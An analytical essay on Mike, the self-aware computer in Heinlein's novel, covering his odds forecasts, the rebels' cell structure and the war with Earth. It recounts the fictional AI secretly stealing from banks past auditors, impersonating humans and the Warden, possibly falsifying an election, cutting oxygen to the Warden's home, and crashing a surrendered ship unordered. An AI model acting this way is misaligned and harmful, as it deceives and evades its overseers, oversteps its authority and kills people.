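# Mike as strategist and war-fighter of the lunar revolution in Heinlein's The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress

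## Mike before the revolution, and his forecast of one chance in seven

Mike is a computer in Robert A. Heinlein's novel *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966). He becomes self-aware, befriends the man who repairs him and helps a penal colony on the Moon break away from Earth. He is one of the revolution's four founders and its chief planner. The magazine *Worlds of If* serialised a shorter version of the novel from December 1965, and the novel won the Hugo Award, a major science-fiction prize, in 1967.

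The story opens on 13 May 2075. Three million people, the Loonies, live in sealed underground cities on the Moon, which they call Luna. Earth has shipped convicts and political exiles there for roughly a century, but about 95 percent of the inhabitants are free, because they have served their time or were never sentenced. Few can leave, because a long stay in weak gravity permanently changes the body. A Loonie who visits Earth has to avoid anything that might strain his heart, even stairs.

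The Lunar Authority, an Earth-run body under a world organisation called the Federated Nations, governs Luna through a Warden, Mortimer Hobart, who mostly leaves daily life alone. The Authority's control is economic. It has a monopoly on exports, pays farmers the same price for wheat as it did twenty years earlier, and keeps raising the price of the water they grow it with. An electromagnetic launcher, the catapult, throws the grain to Earth, much of it to India. Luna gets its water by mining ice, and every shipment of wheat carries some of that water away.

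Three humans start the revolution with Mike. Manuel Garcia O'Kelly (Mannie), the narrator, is a computer technician who works for the Authority as a private contractor and finds politics boring. Wyoming Knott (Wyoh) is an agitator from the city of Hong Kong in Luna who wants a free market in grain. Professor Bernardo de la Paz (Prof), a political exile and Mannie's old teacher, wants to stop exporting food altogether. Mannie finds them both at a protest meeting on the evening of 13 May, which he attends only because Mike is curious about it. The Warden's guards raid the meeting, and the crowd kills nine of them. By the next morning, Mannie, Wyoh and Prof are hiding in a hotel room with a telephone.

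### How Mike woke, and what he runs

The Authority installed Mike as a HOLMES IV, short for "High-Optional, Logical, Multi-Evaluating Supervisor, Mark IV". Mannie renamed him after Mycroft Holmes, Sherlock's brother, who solves problems without leaving his chair. Mike's first job was to calculate paths for unmanned grain freighters and control the catapult, which took less than one percent of his time. The Authority disliked idle capacity, so it kept adding memory banks, neural nets, random-number stores, and boxes that let him direct other computers. Mannie says a human brain has about ten billion neurons. By his third year Mike had more than one and a half times that number of "neuristors", the electronic counterparts of nerve cells, and he then became self-aware.

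Heinlein offers almost no explanation for Mike's self-awareness beyond that count. Mannie says psychologists believe self-awareness appears automatically once a brain has enough connecting paths, and he cannot see why it should matter whether the paths are protein or platinum. Nobody planned for Mike to become self-aware, but the designers did build the HOLMES IV to give tentative answers on insufficient data, an ability his friends will rely on heavily.

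Mannie noticed the change when Mike answered a question with something extra. He spent an hour testing Mike with about a hundred questions, and only two of the answers differed from what the machine should have produced. That left Mannie half convinced. Within a week he was sure, and he told nobody.

By May 2075 Mike has been awake for about a year. He runs the catapult, guides manned ships, and operates all of Luna's telephones and its voice and video links with Earth. In Luna City, Novy Leningrad and several smaller settlements he manages air, water, temperature, humidity and sewage. He keeps the Authority's accounts and payroll and, under lease, those of many firms and banks. The newspapers also set their type through him.

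Mike cannot control or access everything in Luna. Hong Kong in Luna runs its own air, water and power, although its telephone calls pass through Mike and he stores the records of one of its clinics. Anyone can switch off the microphones in meeting halls by hand. Mike also cannot open a file that somebody else has locked until a person gives him the password from outside, even if he already knows it.

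When Wyoh hears about Mike in chapter 4, her first thought is to blow him up. Mannie answers that telephones and tube trains would fail at once, then light and power everywhere except Hong Kong, then breathable air, warmth and pressure. He says many people would die and the rest would be too busy to think about politics. He blames the Authority, which found it cheaper to load every job onto one machine than to build separate systems with backups. He tells her it would be smarter to get Mike on their side.

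### The friendship and the joke agreement

Mannie corrects Mike by appealing to his sense of humour. Early that May Mike issues a janitor a pay cheque for ten million billion dollars more than the man has earned. The Authority calls in Mannie, who locks the door, puts down his tools and asks for an explanation. Mike wants to know whether it was funny. Mannie says it was, but that some jokes stay funny for ever while others, like this one, work only once. Mike promises not to repeat it, and Mannie makes no other repair.

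In the same conversation Mannie learns that Mike chats with no one else. Mike says in a shrill voice that they are all stupid, and Mannie works out that his feelings are hurt. Other people send Mike typed programs, usually in Loglan, an artificial language suited to logic, and none of them has ever stopped to talk. Mannie concludes that Mike is lonely and promises to find him some "not-stupids". He also gives Mike a private telephone number, MYCROFTXXX, built on a letter pattern that no subscriber can have. Mannie makes one wired connection to Mike's speech circuits, and Mike does the switching himself and blocks the line so that no curious technician can remove it.

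That evening Mike reveals that for months he has kept every conversation with Mannie under a privacy lock so that he can replay them and think about them. He calls Mannie "Man my only friend". Wyoh talks with Mike for much of the night, and Prof meets him the next day. Readers have disagreed since 1966 about why he sides with these three. His support matters from the start because nobody can simply program him to commit sabotage. An order he had not discussed beforehand would go into a holding file and set off alarms.

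Mannie and Mike also make their joke agreement during that first visit. Mannie reflects that a curious machine that controls the air supply will think of more pranks, and that the next one might be to leave out the oxygen. He proposes terms, which Mike accepts at once. Mike will tell Mannie about any new joke before trying it. Mannie will say whether it is funny and which kind of funny it is, and will help improve it if they decide to go ahead. If Mike wants his help, both must approve the joke.

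This arrangement has real merit as a safety measure because it gives a human warning and a veto before Mike plays a joke. But it covers only jokes, not anything Mike might do for another reason, such as listening to calls or falsifying accounts, and nothing holds him to it except his wish for company. Mannie alone has the veto. He answers to nobody and means to earn money by "correcting" the jokes he lets through. The Authority that owns Mike and the people whose air he controls have no say, and they cannot object because Mike keeps the arrangement secret at Mannie's request.

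Two episodes in chapter 9 show how well Mannie's veto over Mike's jokes works. When Mannie needs an excuse to visit the computer room, he asks Mike to fall "ill", and Mike chooses to swing the heat and air pressure in the Warden's home up and down. Instead of objecting, Mannie is delighted and suggests adding loud bangs in the air ducts and toilets that run backwards. Later, the security chief has a subordinate dial a series of telephone numbers, and Mike connects each call to the Warden's private residence. Mannie warns him only afterwards that such tricks could give them away, which suggests that Mike had not asked him first.

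### Famine in seven years

Mike's forecasting begins on 14 May, in chapter 6, with small bets. Mannie has bet on the Yankees to win the pennant. Mike puts the odds at 4.72 to 1 against, a chance of about 17 percent, and advises him to buy back the bet. Mike is less confident about horse races, where the results differ so much from his expectations that he suspects thin data, dishonest riders or dishonest horses.

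Mannie then asks Mike, who has heard a recording of the protest meeting, to settle the argument there between Wyoh, who wants Luna to sell its grain freely, and Prof, who wants Luna to keep it. Mike replies that the question has no definite answer as put, and he considers the short and long term separately. In the short term, he says, Wyoh is right. A free market would raise the price of food at the catapult about fourfold and growers' profits about sixfold. Living standards would roughly double, even after accounting for higher prices at home.

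For the long run, Mike first assumes that people will learn to turn any element into any other. Luna could then export for some seven trillion years before using up one percent of its mass. His figures imply exports of about 100,000 tonnes a year. Prof protests that nobody knows how to do this and that Luna is shipping scarce water and organic matter, not rock. Mike admits that he cannot date the discovery, because he has no data for predicting when a genius will appear. A cheap way to send freight up from Earth would also solve the problem, since Earth could then replace the lost material tonne for tonne. Mike expects such a method "on the order of" fifty years ahead, which Mannie takes to mean anything from five years to five hundred.

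Without either rescue, Mike's answer is seven years. Of the several thousand versions of the problem he has run, the most optimistic gives slightly more than twenty years, but it assumes no growth in exports or population and a much greater search for ice. The seven-year figure, which he calls the most probable, assumes that the Authority keeps its policy and everything else continues as it is. He expects food riots in 2082 and no cannibalism until at least two years after that, so the nine years often quoted for cannibalism are a minimum. The forecast leads Wyoh to give up free trade immediately, and it sets the revolution's deadline.

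### One chance in seven

The conspirators now want to know whether they can win. Prof doubts that a machine could judge this, since it would need to know all of history, the current politics and economics of two worlds, psychology, weaponry, and authorities from Machiavelli to Clausewitz. Mannie points out that Mike reads every newspaper and technical journal that comes up from Earth and can take in a thousand history books in an afternoon. They spend two hours defining the problem, and toward the end Mike is supplying more variables than Prof.

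They ask Mike what chance the revolution, under these leaders, has of succeeding before the food riots, against an Earth of eleven billion people. They assume that there will be no miracles, that none of them is a genius, and that some followers are certain to betray them or lose their nerve. Mike offers a pessimistic answer, an optimistic one, or a curve showing a range of probabilities. Mannie wants a single figure instead, like the one-in-six chance of rolling an ace on a die, so the answer doesn't show how uncertain Mike is about the number. After thirteen and a half minutes of silence, a very long time for him, Mike apologises and says they have only one chance in seven of winning.

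Mannie and Wyoh laugh and cheer at the forecast. The evening before, Mannie had told her that he had no interest in lost causes but would risk everything for "one chance in ten", and one in seven is better than that. He explains to the puzzled Mike that Loonies are gamblers by upbringing, because Earth in effect bet their ancestors that they could not stay alive. Another reason to accept the odds is that doing nothing leads to famine. Prof would have gone ahead anyway, because he regards revolution as an art that he practises without expecting to succeed. The figure already includes Mike's help, and he tells them in chapter 7 that without him the odds were "not of the same order".

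Mike states his forecast in two ways that don't match. In chapter 6 he says "one chance in seven", which is a probability of 1/7, or 14.3 percent. A few lines later, at the start of chapter 7, he restates it as "seven to one against us", which means seven losses for every win, a probability of 1/8, or 12.5 percent. One chance in seven is six to one against. Mannie makes the same mistake when he treats ten to one against as one chance in ten. The mistake is odd from Mike, because he had earlier corrected Mannie's rounding of the janitor's cheque. The characters later return to "one chance in seven", so 14.3 percent is the better reading.

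### The odds get worse

In the year between that forecast and the seizure of power in May 2076, Mike gives Mannie two new figures, both lower.

| When | Chapter | Mike's figure | Chance of winning | His reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 May 2075 | 6 | One in seven | 14.3% | The original calculation |
| Later in 2075 | 9 | About one in nine | 11.1% | The crisis is still ahead; the odds will worsen for months |
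| Spring 2076 | 12 | One in thirteen | 7.7% | Sending an agent to Earth adds risk, even though it is necessary |

The agent is Stuart LaJoie, a rich French tourist. Mannie rescues him from an angry gang, and the others recruit him. When Mannie protests at the figure of one in thirteen, Mike patiently explains that a necessary risk is still a risk.

The novelist Jo Walton, in *A self-aware computer and a revolution on the moon* (Reactor, 2010), calls Mike the best character in the book but cannot accept his forecasting. She would have believed a single estimate, but not the constant recalculating. She objects most to the idea that someone can work out the odds and then announce that they will keep getting worse until they get better, which she says "makes no sense."

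Refiguring the odds is easy to defend, because a forecaster who learned new things for a year and never changed his estimate would be ignoring evidence. Walton's second complaint is serious because it involves a basic rule of probability. A consistent forecaster's estimate today must equal the average of the estimates he might hold next month, weighted by how likely he thinks each one is. If he knew for certain that next month's estimate would be lower, he would already have reason to lower today's.

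The rule still lets a forecaster expect bad news most of the time. Suppose that Mike, at one in nine, thinks it 90 percent likely that the coming months will drag the figure down to one in thirteen, and 10 percent likely that a lucky break will raise it. The average comes out right if the lucky break would lift the chance of winning to about 42 percent:

0.9 × 7.7% + 0.1 × 41.9% ≈ 11.1%

He could then truthfully tell Mannie that the odds will probably get worse, as they usually do for a long shot. If the chance of winning is one in seven, then six times out of seven the estimate must eventually fall to zero, so two falls in a row aren't evidence of a mistake. But Mike tells Mannie that the odds *will* get worse for months. That breaks the rule if he means it literally, but not if he is speaking loosely about the most likely course of events.

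A reader who answered Walton in the comments at Reactor gave an example of how the odds could keep falling without contradiction. In it, there is a 14 percent chance that the Warden simply grants elections. If he refuses, there is a 0.19 percent chance that the Loonies take over and Earth accepts it, and failing that, a 0.01 percent chance that they can pound Earth into submission. The total chance of success starts at about one in seven, drops to roughly one in five hundred once the Warden refuses, and later falls to one in ten thousand. The arithmetic is sound, since at each stage the rebels either win or face longer odds. But the example fits the novel badly because nearly all the hope rests on the Warden's early generosity, which the conspirators had told Mike not to assume.

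Mike's stated reasons are harder to defend than his numbers. His estimate should already include any crisis he can foresee, and it should rise with each month that the conspirators avoid arrest. The drop to one in thirteen is even stranger. Mannie recalls in chapter 11 that the original one in seven held only "if certain things were done", and that help on Earth was an indispensable one. The first calculation should therefore have included the danger of sending somebody there. Mike can account for such things, since in the same chapter he estimates that 30 percent of the ways events could fall would require a Loonie to travel to Earth and speak for the rebels.

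Mike may have assumed a safer agent in 2075 than the one the rebels eventually found, a foreigner they had known for little more than a month. Learning otherwise would have been a good reason to lower the odds. But Mike never tells Mannie this, and Walton's complaint still applies to the reason he does give.

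## How Mike organised the conspiracy and helped it take power

Mike's forecast assumes that some of the rebels' followers will betray them, so they need an organisation that can survive betrayal. In chapter 5, before Prof has heard of Mike, he and Mannie sketch versions that people could run by themselves. In chapter 9, they redesign it so that Mike does most of the work.

### Cells of three

Prof wants to divide the conspirators into cells of three, because he thinks a larger group can't agree on even simple matters, let alone when to strike. Each member of a cell leads three more people, who form another cell. A member in the middle of this tree knows his leader, his two cellmates and the three people under him. Prof assumes the police can break anyone they arrest, so arresting this member would give them seven names, including his own.

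The weakness is communication, because messages pass slowly from hand to hand and each arrest cuts off the people below. Mannie, who sees the problem as a circuit, adds sideways links. Each member gets a way, probably a telephone number, to reach one person in a neighbouring cell whose name and face he doesn't know. In Mannie's example, a man called Casimir betrays the six people he knows, which leaves Egbert without a leader. Egbert calls his sideways contact, who is also cut off and passes the message to another stranded man. The third call reaches someone whose leaders are still free, and he sends the message up to the top. The leadership can also see from its route which links have broken. Prof is so impressed that he asks Mannie to head the revolution. Mannie refuses, and in chapter 7 he makes Mike chairman instead.

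With Mike available, the founders drop the sideways links and keep the cells. Every member gets a party name whose first letter gives his level. Mike is Adam Selene, at level A. Mannie, Wyoh and Prof are Bork, Betty and Bill. Each level is three times as large as the one above it:

| First letter | Members at this level | Total, not counting Mike |
|---|---|---|
| B | 3 | 3 |
| C | 9 | 12 |
| D | 27 | 39 |
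| E | 81 | 120 |
| F | 243 | 363 |
| G | 729 | 1,092 |
| H | 2,187 | 3,279 |
| I | 6,561 | 9,840 |
| J | 19,683 | 29,523 |

Mannie's later figures fit this pattern. In early May 2076 the party has twelve thousand members and has reached the J's, so the first eight levels are full and about two thousand people have joined the ninth. At that size, a member who gives up all seven names exposes about one comrade in 1,700, while a member with nobody under him can expose only four.

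Mike connects the conspirators' phone calls and keeps their records. Suppose a member called Daniel recruits Fritz Schultz. Daniel reports that he has a recruit but doesn't give his superiors the name. Mike, speaking as Adam Selene, calls Daniel and gives him the party name "Embrook" for Schultz. Mike also phones Schultz to give him the name and an emergency number that no other member has, not even his cell leader. If Mannie needs to talk to Embrook, he asks Mike, who connects them without revealing the number.

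Mike also makes some decisions alone. When Sidris, one of Mannie's wives, wants to add a twelve-year-old girl to her full cell, the founders debate whether to make an exception to the rules. Mike then admits he has already allowed similar exceptions, including a cell of five, without telling them. Prof replies that a chairman must use his own judgment.

### One machine knows everyone

Some readers have treated this as practical advice. In 1978 the astronomer Carl Sagan credited Heinlein with "useful suggestions for making a revolution" against an oppressive state that runs on computers. In *Moon, revisited*, Wolfe (2018) describes rereading the novel to brush up on cells of three for a resistance manual she was co-writing. She found the reasoning helpful but complained that the rebels undermine much of their own cell structure by relying on Mike for so much.

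Her complaint has merit, because cells work by limiting what each member knows, and Mike knows every member's real name, party name and telephone number. Anyone who could make him talk could identify the whole party at once. He is also housed in the Complex, the Authority's headquarters, where its staff look after him.

The conspirators' rule is to trust Mike with everything and no human with anything, because drugs can break any person, but Mike can't be drugged and feels no pain. He admits enough voltage would destroy his mind, but says nobody could force the secrets out of him. He keeps the party's records in a memory bank that opens only to the voices of his three friends, any one of whom can lock out the other two. Nobody in the Authority will ask for the file, because nobody there knows it exists or that Mike is conscious.

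This arrangement protects well against interrogation, but not against Mike changing sides. Mannie believes Mike can't remove the lock, then concedes that Mike might find a way round it if he wanted to. Mannie is sure Mike would never want to, and calls his trust a bet. The arrangement also makes Mike hard to replace. If he failed, members could pass messages only up and down the tree, without the sideways links Mannie had designed for such a breakdown. The rebels load every job onto one machine, as Mannie had criticised the Authority for doing.

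The founders are also careless in an ordinary human way. Mannie says he knows only his cellmates and the three people under him. But on a visit to Hong Kong in Luna in chapter 11, he worries that his arrest could lead the police to his co-husband Greg and to Sidris, who both belong to Wyoh's cell. Greg, Sidris and Mannie's senior wife, Mimi, are all members of his family, and they fill three of the nine places at level C.

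### Spies and telephones

Mike's first intelligence success comes in chapter 7, on the day of the forecast. He has noticed that the Authority pays many more security staff than its official twenty-seven bodyguards, and he suspects that their names are in a locked file belonging to the security chief, Juan Alvarez. He can't unlock the file himself, so he tells Mannie the password, "Special File Zebra". Mannie repeats it, and Mike reads out the names of about two hundred informers, including the secretary of Wyoh's organisation in Hong Kong in Luna.

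Wyoh wants to kill the Warden's spies. Prof objects that the Warden would replace them and realise that somebody had read his files. On Prof's advice, the rebels recruit the spies into special cells where they can inform only on one another.

Mike can listen through any telephone he controls, even when nobody is using it. Sidris organises small children to follow the spies through Luna City. When a child reports that a spy is near a telephone, Mike is listening before the spy finishes dialling. The children think it is a game, and Sidris has their mothers keep the real reason from them. Hazel Meade, the twelve-year-old recruit, later takes charge of the children. This surveillance gives the rebels the spies' reports half a day before Alvarez sees them, and Mannie credits this with saving seven comrades.

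### Adam Selene

Once any member may need to telephone the chairman, Mike has to pass for a man. The four founders invent Adam Selene, a wealthy married man of about forty with four children and an office in Luna City's financial district. Mannie builds a box that lets Mike speak in twenty voices at once, and records the background noise at the spot where the office would be. Mike adds sounds such as hurried breathing, or running water while a secretary says that Adam is on another call.

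He also plays an assistant who offers to take party business. This is a trap, because members have orders to speak only to Adam. If a member accepts the offer, the leadership warns that member's cell leader not to trust them with anything vital.

Everyone in the party except his three inventors believes Adam is real. So does Mimi, who discusses one of Greg's sermons with him. Alvarez's spies compile a file on Adam's habits, and one is convinced that he spoke to Adam between the acts of *Hamlet*. Each recruit has a different emergency number for Adam, so if a number reaches Alvarez, Mike can tell who supplied it.

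### Stolen money and a hidden catapult

Mike handles millions of dollars and can't see why money is a problem for the rebels. He offers to issue an Authority cheque for whatever they want. Prof points out the danger of trying to cash it, so he and Mike plan to steal the money in small amounts.

Mannie gives the example of Sergei, an eighteen-year-old in his family who belongs to the party. Sergei opens a bank account, and Mike records his deposits as slightly larger than they are and his withdrawals as slightly smaller. When Sergei moves to another town a few months later and transfers the account, Mike triples the balance. Sergei draws most of it out in cash for his cell leader. Both men must report the sum to Adam Selene, so that neither can keep any, and neither knows that Adam is Mike, the computer that keeps the bank's books.

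Mike arranges hundreds of these thefts, each bringing in about 3,000 Hong Kong dollars, which the issuing bank will exchange for about 930 grams of gold. Auditors miss the thefts because they test whether a machine is working correctly and never consider that it might be dishonest. The banks, shops and firms whose books Mike keeps don't know he is robbing them. The thefts bother Mannie, but Prof assures him that Mike has records and can restore everything after the revolution.

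The money goes into the LuNoHo Company, an engineering firm with shares listed in Hong Kong, Zurich, London and New York. Most of its hundreds of employees don't belong to the party. Its main purpose is to build a second catapult, because Mike's plan for fighting Earth depends on throwing rock at it, and the Authority's catapult is an easy target, visible from Earth through a small telescope.

The existing machine pushes its loads at three times Earth's gravity along almost 100 kilometres of track. The new one pushes at ten times Earth's gravity along 30 kilometres. Final speed depends on acceleration multiplied by distance, so the two machines are equally fast:

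speed = √(2 × acceleration × distance) ≈ 2.4 kilometres per second

That is about the speed a load needs to escape the Moon's gravity.

Mike borrows the hiding method from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Purloined Letter", in which a thief conceals a letter by leaving it in plain view. The company admits to a large underground project in the Mare Undarum region but gives the wrong position. Visitors travel part of the way in windowless lorries. Greg, who runs the drilling, shows the Warden round, and the Warden is so shaken by the ride that he leaves after an hour.

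Two men are harmed to keep the site secret. A physicist from Earth is stranded for 72 hours after his drivers, both party members, overturn the lorry, and he returns to Luna City ill from radiation and lack of oxygen. Another man brings a navigation device that could locate the site and has an apparently fatal "accident" with his pressure suit. Mannie alters the device before it goes home with the man's belongings.

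In spring 2076 Mike tests the finished catapult by dropping a load into the southern Indian Ocean. News services on Earth report it as a giant meteor.

### Simon Jester

In chapter 10 Mike starts writing poetry and wants to publish it. Mannie is appalled, but Prof sees a use for it and suggests a pen name. Mike becomes Simon Jester, who writes rude verses about the Warden and his troops and signs them with a little horned devil. Children too young to read distribute party literature, and people outside the party soon join in. Mike estimates that they have put up more than 70,000 stickers of one limerick in Luna City alone.

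Simon also writes to the Warden and advises him to be careful between midnight and four in the morning. Mike then rings the Warden's private number throughout those hours and connects him to members of his staff, who deny having called. The Warden gets so angry that he runs down a ramp and sprains his ankle. On another night, the rebels spread a rumour that somebody has mined the Authority's catapult. Troops search it for hours in pressure suits, and a sergeant dies.

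The propaganda misleads Loonies as well. When the Authority questions seventy-one men and boys named Simon, the party spreads a story that one of them is four years old. Mannie says the story was untrue "but very effective."

### The seizure of power

By May 2076 the rebels are trying to calm things down and have paused the Simon Jester campaign. Mike has broken the Warden's code and read his appeals for more troops, and the party is short of steel, weapons and members.

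Then six Peace Dragoons rape and murder Marie Lyons, an eighteen-year-old clerk at the Complex, and kill a woman who finds her body. The Dragoons are convict troops whom Earth sent after the deaths of the nine guards. Mike overhears Alvarez and the Dragoons' commander arguing about a cover-up and alerts his three friends. Prof decides to start the revolution at once and gives most of the orders that follow.

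Prof has Mike hold back any news to Earth and cut off the Complex's telephones. Finn Nielsen, who leads the party's armed men, has heard a rumour that the Dragoons are killing all the women there. Prof tells Mike to send the party "Finn's version, not the truth", and to invent details if he needs them. Thousands of members go into the revolution believing this false report of a massacre.

Much of the fighting begins without any order. When Mannie reaches a tube station in Luna City, a crowd has already overrun the passport guards, and three Loonies are dead too, including a boy of about thirteen. Mannie takes an identity tag from a dead guard and telephones the name to Prof. Posing as the guard, Mike calls the man's commander in a hoarse, frightened voice, begs for help and pretends to die mid-call. The commander sends more troops by tube, and Nielsen's men shoot them with laser guns as they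 climb out, with Mannie killing two himself.

The trick works until the Warden keeps his last guards at home. Mike darkens the rest of the Complex and thins the air until people there can barely function. He removes all the oxygen from the Warden's residence, which takes about five minutes, and keeps the level at zero for another five. Then he restores it while Nielsen's men, in pressure suits, break through the airlock.

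The conspirators had expected everyone to survive. Prof wanted the Warden alive because they could always kill him later. The Warden survives with permanent brain damage. None of his thirteen guards survives, and Mannie remarks dryly that lack of oxygen seems to have broken their necks, admitting that Nielsen's men killed them.

Prof also decides that the informers must die and takes responsibility for their deaths. Mike, as Adam Selene, announces their names and addresses without asking anyone to act, and most are dead within hours.

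According to Campbell's *False Gods and Libertarians* (2017), most critics who discuss the novel's politics think the revolt would have failed without Mike. Mannie also says in chapter 14 that they could not have taken or held Luna without him.

### Speaking for Adam and for the Warden

Victory creates a problem because the public now expects to see Adam Selene. The founders consider a mask, an actor, and Prof speaking with Mike's voice, and reject them all. Mike asks why he can't show a face. Mannie says that a moving picture would take ten million decisions a second, too many even for him. Mike then produces a moving picture on the hotel room's screen, and Wyoh corrects the hairline and asks for dimples. The next morning Adam tells all Luna to go back to work. He announces that the LuNoHo Company will temporarily run the Authority's services, and doesn't mention that his own party controls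 it.

The rebels must keep this from Earth for now because they have only a handful of rock missiles ready. Mike talks to the Authority in the Warden's voice and sends invented news, while the grain shipments continue on schedule. Mannie and Nielsen smash the visiting Earth scientists' transmitter and threaten them at gunpoint. The deception lasts about six weeks, until some of the scientists get a message out using a transmitter they hid in a large telescope. The Authority then writes to the Warden demanding that he deny the "hoax".

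The rebels reply with a Declaration of Independence dated 4 July 2076. Late on 2 July, Prof presents the text to the temporary Congress he has used to keep Luna's would-be politicians busy. Mike helps by leaving the more sympathetic opinions out of the day's news from Earth, which makes the Loonies angrier and more united. As opponents tire and go home, party members fill their seats. Congress then passes the text unchanged, as Adam proposes from the screen.

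### The election

While Mannie and Prof are on Earth arguing for independence, Wyoh and Mike hold an election for a Congress of three hundred. They draw up a list of preferred candidates, and Mike telephones each one as Adam to ask them to stand. He then announces the vote with only ten days' notice. More than two thousand people enter, but the party's candidates are ready from the first day.

Voters state their choices aloud at the banks, and clerks enter them into the banks' computers. The results are out minutes after voting ends. Nearly everyone Wyoh and Mike wanted has won. Mannie, who didn't know he was a candidate, has seven thousand votes, and his nearest rival has fewer than a thousand.

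When Wyoh tells Mannie about the election in chapter 21, he remembers the enormous pay cheque Mike issued to a janitor. He wonders whether his true vote count was seven thousand, or seven hundred, or just his family and friends, and decides to question Mike privately. His suspicion is reasonable, because Mike has already falsified bank records for the party hundreds of times. But by Wyoh's account, the party could have won without fraud, because it had prepared early, had friends at the newspapers, and faced divided opponents. Mannie had also become popular after the police in Kentucky jailed him over his plural marriage. The voters couldn't have settled the question, since they had watched the clerks enter their choices but had no way to check the count.

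## How Mike fought the war with Earth

In chapter 21 Mike tells the rebels' inner circle that they need open war soon, and that Earth has to strike first. Luna would lose an all-out war, so the rebels must provoke Earth into an attack that uses only part of its strength. Congress votes to stop the grain shipments, a day after Mike shut down the catapult and blamed a technical fault. The rebels order Earth's ships to keep away from the Moon. They also pose as trapped Earth scientists running a secret radio station, which reports riots and splits among the Loonies. Mannie can't tell whether Mike devised the plan and coaxed the others into thinking it was theirs, or Prof devised it and Mike sold it to them.

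### The landing

The attack comes on 12 October 2076, two months into the embargo. Six troopships land, and a command ship stays in orbit. They approach round the far side of the Moon, where Mike has no radar, and skim the mountain tops. He never sees any of them for more than eight minutes at a time, and he has to infer most of the landing sites from their tracks.

Mike can't reach Mannie at once, so he imitates Mannie's voice to give orders. He alerts the crews at the old catapult and tells Greg, at the hidden second catapult, to use his own judgment if the line stays dead for four hours. When Greg sends the family his love, Mike, still speaking as Mannie, answers with an embarrassed catch in the throat. He also closes the armoured doors next to his own part of the Complex, stops the tube trains and reserves the long-distance telephone lines for official calls.

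Mike can do little about the fighting in the tunnels. He has no weapons there, and cutting the oxygen, as he did to the Warden, would backfire because the soldiers wear pressure suits and most of the Loonies facing them don't. The Loonies win without his help and without orders from anyone. Men, women and children rush the soldiers with kitchen knives and bare hands on the ramps, where people used to Earth's gravity can barely keep their feet. In chapter 24, Heinlein puts the dead at more than two thousand soldiers and more than three times as many Loonies, or about one Loonie in every five hundred. Ludmilla, the youngest of Mannie's wives, is among them.

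Mike is far more useful against ships. The rebels have turned miners' laser drills into guns that can burn out a ship's sensors. Mike aims four of them himself and tells human crews where to point the rest. The guns blind the command ship as it comes in to land, and its one missile crashes without a nuclear explosion. The ship's crew then hands Mike control, and he deliberately crashes the ship. When Mannie asks whether it was too late to save them, Mike says that crashing it "seemed the prudent course."

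No human ordered this, and the people he killed had just trusted him with their lives. Secrecy might explain it, because survivors could have told Earth about the drills. The rebels later boast of a secret weapon, and Mike puts the chance that the ship got a report out at less than one in a thousand. But he never gives secrecy as his reason, and Mannie doesn't press him for one.

That same evening Mike kills off Adam Selene. Mannie telephones Adam with other people listening, and an unfamiliar voice says that Adam was in the upper levels of Churchill, a settlement that has lost its air. In private Mike explains that he and Prof had already agreed to retire Adam when the right moment came. Adam would be useful to Luna as a dead hero. If Prof objects, rescuers could still find Adam alive in a sealed room.

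Prof approves, stops at Churchill, and identifies a body of the right size and skin colour with a burned face. Mannie never asks whether it was a Loonie or one of the invaders. The body lies in state in Luna City, where one admirer proposes embalming it, as the Soviets did Lenin. Mike listens to every word of the speeches. The city then recycles the body, as it does all its dead.

### How much damage a rock can do

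Mike first proposed throwing rocks at Earth on 14 May 2075, and Mannie took it for a joke. A load leaves the catapult at about 2.4 kilometres per second, and Earth's gravity speeds it up to about 11 as it falls. Energy grows with the square of speed, so the load lands with roughly twenty times the energy the catapult gave it.

Mike says that 100 tonnes of rock would hit with 6.25 × 10¹² joules, which "approaches" a two-kilotonne atomic bomb. His figures are easy to check:

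energy per kilogram = ½ × (11,000 m/s)² ≈ 60 million joules

energy of 100 tonnes = 100,000 × 60 million ≈ 6 × 10¹² joules

A kilogram of TNT releases about 4.2 million joules. Each kilogram of rock carries about 14 times as much energy, so the whole load is equivalent to about 1.4 kilotons of TNT. Mike's slightly higher energy figure fits a speed of 11.2 kilometres per second and equals 1.5 kilotons. His figure in joules is right, but it is generous to say that the yield "approaches" two kilotons.

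Air resistance would also reduce the energy of the impact. A rock falling straight down pushes through about ten tonnes of air for every square metre of its front. The novel doesn't give the rock's shape, but a 100-tonne cylinder two metres across might lose 15 to 30 percent of its energy, leaving between 1 and 1.3 kilotons at impact.

Wyoh points out that Earth has 100-megatonne bombs, fifty thousand times as powerful as one of Luna's rocks. Mike answers that such a bomb does only about thirteen hundred times as much damage, because it wastes most of its energy on a small space. He is right. Blast radius grows with the cube root of the yield, and the damaged area grows with the square of the radius, so the ratio is 50,000 to the power of two-thirds, or about 1,360. Many small rocks therefore do more damage than one bomb with the same total energy, and Luna has plenty of rock.

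Later chapters are inconsistent with these modest numbers. The rebels warn Earth that their rocks are as destructive as hydrogen bombs. In the first pass they aim twelve at Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, which houses North America's space defence command. Together, twelve rocks carry about 18 kilotons, a little more than the Hiroshima bomb. After the second day's strikes Mike reports that the mountain is gone, but even fifty rocks would have had far too little energy to remove it.

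### From the catapult to the target

Work crews empty the grain barges and fill them with rock. At the second catapult they put steel jackets around solid rock cylinders, because the launcher's magnetic field can't grip bare stone, and the supply of steel limits how many they can make. They leave out the braking rockets, keep small thrusters for steering sideways, and alter the barges' radios so that ground control in India can't take them over.

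Mike controls how long each rock takes to reach Earth by adjusting its launch speed. A change of about one percent can halve or double the journey, which can be as short as ten hours, but hardly affects the speed at impact. He and Prof choose a little over three days. This gives the public time to hear the warnings, and lets Mike wait until Earth's rotation has turned each target towards the Moon. He can then follow the rock by radar in its last minutes and adjust its course. He would consider a miss of fifty metres large.

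How far he can shift a rock depends on how early he acts:

shift at the target ≈ sideways speed × time left

Changing a rock's velocity by 10 metres per second an hour before landing moves the point of impact by about 36 kilometres, and doing so three hours before moves it by 108 kilometres. Mannie explains this rule to the war cabinet but says the real calculation isn't quite so simple. Mike can make a rock miss Earth altogether with most of a day left, and can usually drop it in an ocean with an hour left. After that, it may hit people on land.

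Mike has never steered more than one load at a time, but he now has hundreds of rocks in flight, and 29 of them must each hit a different target at the same moment. Spare rocks follow many of these, from a few minutes to three hours behind, to get past Earth's defences and use up its interceptors. Each interceptor is a rocket with a hydrogen warhead and costs far more than a rock.

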